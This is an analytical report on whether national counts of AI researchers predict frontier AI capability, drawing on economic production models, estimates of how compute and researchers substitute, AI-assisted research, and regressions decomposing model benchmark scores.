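# Whether measures of a country's AI talent predict its capability at the frontier

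## What talent measures count and what frontier capability means

Governments and think tanks count AI researchers by country, and many readers take the counts to indicate who will build the strongest AI systems. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026), a well-known count, finds that 41 percent of top AI researchers now work in China and 34 percent in the United States. Yet the strongest models are American. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that US developers built every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, November 2026) still described the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

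A country's AI talent count may not match its frontier capability because it covers the wrong people. It might also cover the right people while something else, most obviously chips, is scarcer. A third possibility is that growth in the number of researchers takes some years to produce better models, in which case the American lead is already ending. Telling these explanations apart requires definitions of talent and frontier capability.

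### Frontier capability and how to measure it

*Frontier capability* means what the strongest general-purpose AI models in the world can do at a given date. A country's frontier capability is what the best general-purpose model built there can do. A lead in video alone would not put China at the frontier in this sense, even though ByteDance's Seedance is, as Gul notes, one of the most capable video generators anywhere.

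No single test captures general capability, so evaluators combine many. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts a large set of benchmarks on one scale. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, uses a similar method that it borrowed from exam marking, item response theory. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

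pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty (δ) equals the model's ability (θ). CAISI fits θ and δ to all the results together, then sets the scale so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. In its spring 2026 test, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving the same task were about twelve times as high.

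Few people have a feel for such points, so analysts convert them into time. The *capability lag* is the time between the first model anywhere to reach a given score and the first model from a given country to reach it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes this backward-looking measure from a forecast of how long a laggard will need to reach today's best score, which can be much longer. For the Chinese frontier in July 2026, scaling01 estimated a lag of about five months and a catch-up time of nearly nine months.

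The lag also depends a lot on the choice of tests. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Beijing start-up Moonshot, was about five months behind on Epoch AI's scale but only a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards short coding and agent tasks. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI, which had committed to its tests in advance and included non-public ones, estimated a lag of eight months. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores instead of dates and put China's shortfall at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). All of these comparisons put the United States ahead, but a lag of eight months needs explaining far more than one of six weeks, so anyone asking whether talent predicts capability has to choose a measure of capability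 first.

Frontier capability is also distinct from research output, adoption and military use. A country can lead in research papers while its best model trails, and because the usual talent counts start from lists of paper authors, they will predict research output almost by construction. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, argue that the United States and China are in at least five races, including innovation, bringing AI into national security organisations, and bringing it into the wider economy. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to reach artificial general intelligence.

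Talent probably affects each of these differently. Putting AI into hospitals and factories takes many competent engineers but few star researchers, so the number of engineering graduates might predict adoption fairly well but frontier capability poorly. Military use also depends on procurement and on what officers are willing to trust.

### The four inputs

Building a frontier model takes people, computing power, data and money. The *AI Talent Report*, written by the White House Council of Economic Advisers in January 2025, describes how developers use computing power to train models on large volumes of data, while skilled workers write the algorithms, run the training and maintain the hardware. *Talent* means these skilled workers. The report includes chip engineers and data-centre technicians, but most talent counts cover only researchers.

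*Compute* is the computing power used for AI, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or number of chips. *Training compute* is used to produce a final model, and *research compute* is used to run the experiments that improve methods. Researchers need research compute to find out whether their ideas work.

What the experiments buy is *algorithmic efficiency*, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Multiply the two and you get *effective compute*:

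effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Buying chips raises the first factor, and researchers mostly work on the second, which can improve a great deal. By Epoch AI's estimates, the American company xAI used about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, which was released in February 2025 and scores 139 on the index. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released nine months later, used roughly an eightieth of that compute and scores 145. Moonshot's ingenuity does not explain all of the difference. Methods spread during those nine months, and K2 Thinking reasons at length before it answers, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Followers in general can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Those outputs are part of the third input, data, which also includes the text, code and other material that models learn from.

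Capital matters mainly because it buys the other three inputs. The Council put labour alone at 29 to 49 percent of frontier labs' total costs. An assessment that scores a country on investment, chips and researchers therefore counts much of the same strength twice.

Money can't buy what a government keeps off the market, though. The main example is chip *export controls*, which forbid companies to sell certain chips, or the machines for making them, to certain countries without a government licence. The Associated Press reports in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) that US-led controls have cut China off from the most advanced of both, so a Chinese lab with plenty of cash cannot simply order them. The market for people is also less open than it was. Semafor reports that Beijing now restricts overseas travel for AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek. Money also has to reach someone who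 wants to build a frontier model. According to scaling01, Europe has the money and the talent but has shown no meaningful interest in competing.

Opinion on which input decides the AI race has changed repeatedly. Around 2018 many favoured data. Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers* argued that China's enormous online population gave it an edge, and Di's *China's AI Strategy* still ties supremacy to capturing the data of billions of people, alongside attracting talent. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that the errors of language models fall along a smooth curve as developers add compute, data and model size. Attention moved to compute, and in October 2022 the US government based a policy on it, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, soon countered, citing a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, that talent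 was in some ways more important than compute. That view reached a far bigger audience in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese lab short of chips, released a model close to the best American ones and US technology stocks lost a trillion dollars in value. By June 2026 the claim was in the headline of CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026). Five months later *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) returned to chips, listing export controls among the reasons why Chinese models might slip as much as nine months behind. Each shift followed an event that drew attention to one input. A *net assessment*, which compares two rivals' strengths and weaknesses by weighing all the inputs together and looking at trends, is harder to write and to sum up in a headline.

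### What a count of researchers counts

A *talent measure* is any count or share of AI researchers credited to a country. Analysts credit a researcher to the country where he or she earned a first degree, trained (usually in graduate school), or works. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025, Carnegie Endowment) describes a much-used dataset that records all three countries for 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. In that dataset, the country of the first degree is a rough proxy for country of origin.

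Counting researchers by first degree instead of place of work can change the result greatly. Ma and Yang find that 57 percent of top researchers took their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States. The gap is much wider than by place of work because so many Chinese graduates go abroad. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) describes how heavily American technology companies rely on these graduates.

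Counting researchers by where they work comes closest to measuring the talent a country's labs have today. Counting them by where they earned their first degrees can help predict talent further ahead, since today's graduate may be leading a research team in ten years, but only if one can also predict where graduates will live. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that the competition is between whole systems for attracting, keeping and productively deploying people. A headcount roughly reflects how well a country attracts and keeps people, but not how productively it deploys them.

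A worse problem is that conference authors are not the staff of frontier labs. Ma and Yang drew more than 10,000 names from the roughly 25,700 authors at NeurIPS 2025. A company that keeps its best methods secret will be underrepresented in such a sample, however good its people are. Google was the top institution in the 2022 edition, and Peking University was in 2025. The count alone doesn't show whether Google lost ground or just published less.

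The few public figures on the teams themselves differ from the conference figures and from each other. *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites an analysis by *The Economist* in which 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held a degree from a Chinese university. It also cites a leaked list in which half of the first team at Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. Both labs hire largely in the United States, so neither figure should match a worldwide share. Still, the figures for two American companies pursuing the same goal differed by a factor of about three, a difference that a national count would not show.

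Some analysts judge the quality of a country's talent by its results. The Council of Economic Advisers found that China awards nearly twice as many doctorates in science and engineering as the United States. It then observed that most top labs and notable models were American, and suggested that the United States may therefore have the more talented workforce overall. That may be true, but talent inferred from a country's models cannot then be used to predict those models, because the reasoning would be circular.

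### Four claims about talent

People who say that talent decides the AI race may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The mildest claim is that talent *correlates* with capability, meaning that at a given date, countries with more researchers have better models. This is very likely true across all countries, because most have few AI researchers and no model near the frontier. But between the United States and China, the comparison that most worries policymakers, the country with more researchers has the weaker models, according to current figures by place of work.

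Talent *forecasts* capability if adding today's talent count to what we know about today's models improves predictions of the best models some years from now. A measure that doesn't correlate with current capability can still forecast later capability. If new researchers take five years to show up in results, China's gains in talent by 2025 would become visible around 2030. Talent can also forecast capability without causing it. Researchers move to where the money and chips are, so their arrival may be a good sign that a lab is about to do well.

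Talent *causes* capability if adding researchers, with everything else held fixed, would produce better models. Hardly anyone doubts this for a lab's first hundred researchers, but it is less clear how much the next thousand add. Economists express this effect as an *output elasticity*, the percentage rise in output from a one percent rise in one input. If 10 percent more researchers yield 2 percent more output, the elasticity is 0.2.

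Finally, talent may be the *binding constraint*, the input that would raise output most if a country had a little more of it, given how much it has of the others. This would have to be true to justify a government putting its next billion into scholarships instead of data centres, and whether it is true can differ from country to country. Ma and Yang observe that elite researchers drive advances in AI and conclude that competition between models is "essentially a proxy competition for talent." The conclusion does not follow, because other inputs, such as electricity, also cause those advances.

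The claims can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that a frontier project needs 300 good researchers, and that once it has them, only more chips improve the model.

| Country | Good researchers | Chips | Rank of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20,000 | 3 |
| B | 600 | 100,000 | 1 |
| C | 900 | 10,000 | 4 |
| D | 1,500 | 60,000 | 2 |

Researchers are essential in this example, since B, the leader, could not compete if it lost 400 of them. But the rank correlation between researchers and models is exactly zero, because all four countries have enough researchers to compete. Adding a fifth country with 50 researchers and no model would make the correlation positive, but would not help predict which of the other four leads.

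The example assumes that surplus researchers cannot make up for missing chips. In economic terms, it sets the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to zero. Inputs are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If D's extra 1,200 researchers could find methods that get twice as much out of each chip, D would overtake B, and a count of researchers would have some predictive value.

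## Economic models of how researchers and compute combine

Whether country D's surplus researchers could make up for its missing chips depends on how researchers and compute combine to produce better AI methods. Economists have modeled this process with equations and tried to estimate their parameters. Data are limited and the estimates differ, but the equations can still be used to work out what would have to be true for a count of researchers to predict which country leads.

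### Compute enters twice

The model has two steps. The first is the earlier formula for effective compute,

E = T × M,

with T for training compute and M, for methods, for algorithmic efficiency. The second step describes how research improves M. Economists usually build on a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones, in which

Ṁ = g · M^φ · R^λ.

Ṁ is the improvement in efficiency per year, and R is research effort, which researchers and research compute produce together. The constant g sets the scale. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for people duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent φ is below 1 when ideas get harder to find, meaning each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

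Compute appears in both steps, as T and as part of R, while researchers appear only in the second. How much that matters depends on the long-run effect of extra research effort, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from growth rates. If efficiency grows steadily, a lab with permanently 1 percent more research effort than a rival ends up with methods λ/(1 − φ) percent more efficient. This quantity equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the lab's methods end up about 1 percent more efficient. That figure could easily be off by a factor of two, since estimates of efficiency growth for large models range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year.

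The model leaves out data, and it gives engineers no credit for getting a huge training run to work at all.

### What a lead in researchers is worth

Research effort needs a formula of its own. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have used since 1928:

R = K^α · L^(1 − α).

K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, and α is the output elasticity of research compute. The output elasticity of researchers is 1 − α because doubling both inputs in this formula doubles research effort.

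Suppose country A has 1 unit of researchers and 10 of compute, and country B has 1.2 units of researchers and 1 of compute. B's 20% lead in researchers is about the same as China's lead over the United States in the Carnegie count by place of work. The tenfold gap in compute is a round number, not an estimate.

| | Researchers | Compute | Research effort at α = 0.2 | Research effort at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
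| Country A | 1 | 10 | 1.58 | 5.01 |
| Country B | 1.2 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| A divided by B | | | 1.37 | 4.7 |

A leads in both cases, but by very different margins. B would lead only if α were below about 0.07. A smaller compute gap would help B a great deal if α is low. At an α of 0.2, B leads as long as A has less than about twice its compute, whereas at 0.7, an 8 percent advantage in compute is enough to cancel B's 20 percent advantage in people.

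The comparison so far covers only research effort. If A also has ten times B's training compute, and each 1% increase in research effort raises efficiency by 1%, A's effective compute is about 14 times B's at α = 0.2 and 47 times at α = 0.7. At α = 0.2, B would need 1.8 units of researchers to match A's research effort and about 32 to match its effective compute.

Those figures assume that discoveries stay in the country that makes them. If methods spread immediately, both countries have the same algorithmic efficiency and A's effective compute is ten times B's. The number of researchers in B then has no influence on who leads, because A can use their discoveries too. In reality methods spread with a delay, so the actual ratio of effective compute falls between these two cases. Talent counts based on published papers cover the researchers whose discoveries spread fastest.

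The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1. The constant-elasticity function lets it take any value:

R = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much compute counts relative to researchers, and ρ is only shorthand. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas function with α = γ. As σ falls to zero, researchers and compute become perfect complements, and the formula reduces to

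R = min(K/n, L),

where n is the compute each researcher needs and "min" picks the smaller of the two numbers. A researcher without n units of compute produces nothing, and any compute beyond that goes to waste. The result for the two countries now depends entirely on n.

| Compute each researcher needs (n) | A's research effort | B's research effort | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | B |
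| 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | A, fivefold |

When each researcher needs half a unit, both countries have chips to spare and ranking them by headcount is correct. When each needs 5 units, B can equip only one in six of its researchers. So we can't learn much about either chips or talent from the common remark that they are complements until we know n, the number of units each researcher needs. n may rise over time if the experiments worth running grow along with the models.

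### Fifty years of American data

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use the lower value in the example, 0.2, to explain five decades of progress in AI. They derived it from US official statistics on research organisations, not from AI data. A firm that minimises its costs keeps buying whichever input adds more per dollar until they all add the same, so in a competitive market each input's share of spending equals its output elasticity. In 2017, US organisations in scientific research and development paid their employees about 80 percent of the value they added. That makes the elasticity of researchers 0.8 and leaves 0.2 for everything else, which Douglas and Verstyuk assign to computing. For the US economy as a whole, the remainder is 0.45.

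They checked the formula against historical data. They measured K by converting US investment in computers into FLOP per second at each year's prices and subtracting depreciation, and L by counting US computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Their outputs were AI papers, AI patents, the ratings of chess programs, scores on one language benchmark and one image benchmark, and their own index, built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset. They fitted only one number per series, the average level of productivity. The formula accounted for between 66 percent (image classification) and 93 percent (patents) of the variation. It also offers an explanation for why papers and patents doubled every ten years while computing power doubled about every two, because at an elasticity of 0.2, growth in computing power raises output a fifth as fast.

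Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that people underrate researchers, because research output rises almost in proportion to their number. If that held at the frontier, headcounts would deserve a lot of weight. But the payroll share describes research organisations of every kind in 2017, and frontier labs spend very differently. The Council of Economic Advisers puts labour's share of frontier labs' costs at 29 to 49 percent. By the same reasoning, that gives an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, if one counts all other costs as compute and ignores the fact that some of that compute goes to final training runs.

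The historical series have problems too. The compute series covers all computers in the United States, on the assumption that AI's share of them stayed constant. That share probably grew a lot, since Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 percent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. The benchmark index, the output closest to frontier capability, doubled every two and a half to three years, far faster than papers did over the whole period. There are two possible explanations if we ignore growth in the number of researchers. If the compute available to AI research doubled every six months, as the training compute of leading models did between 2010 and 2022, an elasticity of 0.2 fits well. If it doubled every two years, like computing power in general, the elasticity would have to be 0.7 or 0.8. The first explanation is more plausible, but Douglas and Verstyuk could not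 test it because they had no direct series for the compute used in AI research.

A time series for one country in which researchers, chips and scores all rise together also can't show what happens when a country has many researchers but few chips. That requires cases where the numbers of researchers and chips don't rise together.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) related the improvement of computer-vision models over the usual baseline to their compute and their teams' human capital. It scored human capital with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers to predict citations and journal rank from researchers' records. Across 136 models from 2012 to 2021, one percent more compute went with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and one percent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 percent, a little less than twice as much. These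 estimates imply a share of about 35 percent of research spending for compute, which was already unusually high, since capital took only 3 to 20 percent in most US science and engineering fields.

The models were very small by today's standards, and the compute figures cover only the model in each paper, excluding the experiments behind it. Besiroglu and colleagues also assumed that every team could build on the same published methods, which was reasonable in 2021 but is less so now that the leading labs keep much of their work secret. Their result is best read as a baseline from before the era of large language models, when skilled researchers with modest hardware could still advance the frontier.

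### Four labs and two answers

The only direct estimate for frontier labs comes from two economists. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, gathered 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the labs responded when researchers became more expensive relative to compute. For a lab that minimises its costs, the constant-elasticity formula implies

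ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where w is the wage, r is the price of compute and ln is the natural logarithm. If wages double relative to the price of compute and labs respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they don't change the mix at all, σ is 0.

The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then changed only the measure of compute, replacing raw research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. This number is x · K/T, where K is research compute, T is the compute for a full training run, and x reflects how much a lab can learn from smaller tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. With this measure, the estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable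 from zero, the value for perfect complements.

The two answers differ because one measures compute in FLOPs and the other in frontier-sized experiments, and their prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Over the period, the share of the labs' spending that went to compute grew, while the share that went to wages shrank. A FLOP became much cheaper relative to a researcher, and when spending shifts towards the input that is getting cheaper, the inputs are substitutes. But models grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages did, and when spending shifts towards the input that is getting more expensive, that suggests the inputs are complements. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether a new idea has to work at close to full size before anyone can trust it, or whether a skilled researcher can judge it from a small test.

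These data cannot answer the question because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, they had no figures for research compute. They instead divided Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training as on research in 2024. They applied this ratio to every lab in every year, so the number of frontier experiments that a lab's research compute allows never changes in their data. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second regression and cancels out, so the estimate of −0.10 depends only on how headcounts moved with relative wages. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

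The ratio now looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 percent to experiments, with similar proportions at Chinese companies. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, the error would shift only the constant and would not affect either estimate. But if labs devoted a rising share of compute to experiments as they grew, both estimates would change.

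Even the first estimate depends on the sample and on how compute is priced. With data from 2020 onwards only, it drops to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. With a different way of pricing compute it is 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements. The headcounts also include product and operations staff. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Someone who was already confident about σ has no reason to change their mind based on these estimates.

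Still, the two estimates have very different consequences for a country with many researchers but few chips. The table shows how many researchers a country with a tenth of a rival's research compute needs to match the rival's research effort, if compute and researchers have equal weight (γ = 0.5).

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers needed, relative to the rival |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
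| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | No number is enough; research effort stays below a fifth of the rival's |
| 0 | No number is enough; research effort stays at a tenth if the rival has no chips to spare |

At an elasticity of 2.58, a large country could plausibly make up for a shortage of research chips by training more researchers, and a count of its researchers would help to predict its algorithmic efficiency. It would still need compute to train its final models. If it also has only a tenth of the rival's training compute, it needs methods ten times as efficient to match the rival, which takes about 30 times as many researchers as the rival has. At an elasticity of zero, its surplus researchers add nothing, like country D's.

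Better methods may also need a lot of compute to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to frontier scale. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that is typical, researchers in a country with few chips could invent a method that helps rivals with more chips far more than it helps them.

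### When AI systems do the research

In all these estimates the researchers are human. Once AI systems can do research, the labour term changes. Whitfill and Wu write it, for an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, as

L = H + M · I/c.

H is the number of human researchers, I is *inference compute*, the compute a lab spends on running models, and c is the effective compute needed to run one AI researcher. Dividing M · I by c gives the number of AI researchers the lab can run. Algorithmic efficiency, M, appears here because better methods let each AI researcher run on less compute. Compute now enters the model a third time, in the term that previously counted only human researchers.

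A small amount of AI labour is enough to reverse the ranking of countries A and B. If both devote the same share of their compute to AI researchers of the same quality, B's 20 percent lead in labour disappears once AI adds 22 percent to A's human workforce. When AI has doubled A's workforce to 2 units, B's has grown to 1.3.

Labs may already be past that point in hours, though not in output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June 2026 the company's coding agents ran for less time than its research staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices customers pay, or roughly $150,000 over a working year, and the top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. An agent's workday is worth less than a researcher's, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than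 these figures suggest. But a lab short of chips could use this much compute for agents only by taking it from experiments or customers.

Better models also make each researcher more productive, which gives an advantage to whoever already has the best ones. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of this effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity boost from using Claude. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the boost works out to about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a lab whose internal models were a little over two points ahead of a rival's would gain as much as B gains from its extra 20 percent of researchers. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold boost is very likely an overestimate, so the true gain per point is probably lower. They calculate that if the gain were about 15 percent per point,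 progress would start to accelerate without any more people or chips.

How much the extra AI labour achieves again depends on the elasticity of substitution. If researchers and frontier experiments are perfect complements and compute is already the scarcer input, more labour of any kind is useless. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that this rules out the strong versions of the compute bottleneck, because labour growth had accelerated and compute growth had not. He still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later.

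That is a fair reading, with two reservations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the factor of two. Anthropic also has a great deal of compute. If researchers and compute are perfect complements, extra labour still helps while there are spare chips, so a speed-up at Anthropic is compatible with a bottleneck at a lab with a tenth of its chips.

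Tadepalli takes the argument further by dropping the assumption that AI can do everything a researcher does. In his model AI can perform a share s of research tasks, only humans can perform the rest, and the tasks are complements. As s rises, weight shifts from researchers to compute. But while any human-only tasks remain, research effort can never exceed

H / (1 − s)^(1/(1 − σ)),

however much compute a lab has. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and his central value is 0.61. The ceiling is proportional to the number of human researchers, so people can become the scarce input again if AI labour becomes plentiful enough. The table applies his formula to three cases, counting AI labour in units of one human researcher.

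| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour per human researcher | Gain in research effort from 1 percent more human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 10 | 0.81 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 | 0.11 percent |
| 90 percent | 1,000 | 0.69 percent |

The number of researchers is thus a good guide to a country's capability while AI can do only half the work, a poor one when AI can do most of it and compute is limited, and a good one again if compute becomes abundant but humans still have to do the last tenth of the tasks. Which case applies depends on whether AI learns new tasks faster than it gets cheaper to run. Tadepalli estimated both rates and ran 200,000 simulations to allow for uncertainty in them. In 80 percent of the simulations, the cost of running AI fell more slowly than AI learned new tasks. In the long run of his model, the supply of AI labour then limits progress and the number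 of human researchers hardly matters. He leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and including it would probably make chips matter even more relative to researchers.

His estimate of how fast AI learns new tasks relies on METR's *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The trend is fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to include the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. There is less support for extending the trend from METR's tasks, which are mostly software with checkable answers, to research as a whole. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America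 reports that models did much worse on these. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This weakness may last for a while, because developers improve models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best where a computer can check them at once. Nobody can check at once whether a new research direction was a good choice. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this explanation. People there still set priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce. Between February and July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a human to step in at least once. But an Anthropic test cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggests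 the weakness may not last long. In the test, which covered decisions about what to do next in AI research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025.

If judgement remains the scarce input, the usual talent counts measure it badly. Every formula above treats L as a quantity in which enough ordinary researchers equal one outstanding one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. AI makes the objection more pressing because it first takes over well-defined work, which many competent people can do. A country's thousandth-best researcher would then add less to its frontier capability than before, while its ten best might add more, since each could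 direct hundreds of agents, provided the country has the chips to run them.

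## Statistical studies of what explains model performance

The economic models leave open how much skilled people add once a lab has its chips. Finished AI models offer another way to study this. Each has a score, a developer and a rough compute figure, so researchers can estimate how much of the variation in scores is associated with compute and how much is left for other causes, including talent. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, which would leave little for a count of researchers to predict.

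### Splitting a score into four parts

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as six times the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. Then they fitted

ln(yᵢ / (1 − yᵢ)) = β₀ + β · log₁₀ cᵢ + δₜ + νⱼ + εᵢ.

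The left-hand side is the log-odds of yᵢ, model i's score as a fraction, and cᵢ is the model's training compute. The term δₜ is progress shared by everyone who released a model in period t, νⱼ is the effect specific to developer j, and εᵢ is the variation between models that the other terms don't explain. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

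The other effects are easier to understand as multiples of training compute. A developer effect of ν raises scores as much as multiplying training compute by 10^(ν/β). This factor is 2.3 for DeepSeek and 60.5 for Microsoft, whose models score as if they had 60.5 times the compute of comparable models from small developers. Shared progress from the first period to the last had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. Among models from the same developer, after allowing for release date, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

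Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. The far higher figure for the frontier is based only on the best models, which in this dataset were Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last. The table compares those two with two small models that barely passed a low score threshold, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

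| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2 to 84.6 percent | 16.6 to 18.0 percent |
| Training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Change in log-odds from scale | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

A 5,000-fold rise in compute contributed far more than a 7.5-fold gain in shared efficiency. Compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement because GPT-4.5 was less compute-efficient than OpenAI's other models.

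These changes are a better guide than the "80 to 90 percent" figure, which is a share of each model's whole score and so depends on the level of compute at which counting starts. The published coefficients reproduce the shares for the two models, 77 and 88 percent, if the count starts near 10¹⁸ FLOP. If it started at 10²² FLOP, the shares would be 52 and 81 percent.

Below the frontier, efficiency matters much more. This is partly because the comparison holds the score fixed, so compute can fall only if something else improves. But small runs also take little compute to repeat, and a developer aiming for a level that others have already passed can learn from their models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it through distillation, and the compute figure covers only the retraining. The compute needed to reach the same score fell 50-fold among major developers,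 and about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Skill at using compute well may therefore better predict how little compute a country needs to follow the leader than whether it can lead.

### What in the split could be talent

The developer effects include the quality of a company's engineers, its datasets, any stronger models it used as teachers, and how closely it tuned its models to this kind of test, so they don't measure talent alone. The table gives the factors for nine developers, first across all models and then for large models only, calculated from the published coefficients.

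| Developer | All models (small developers = 1) | Large models only (DeepSeek = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 1.3 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 0.6 |
| xAI | 13 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 2.4 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 | 0.2 |
| Google | 6 | 1.1 |
| Meta | 5 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 1 |

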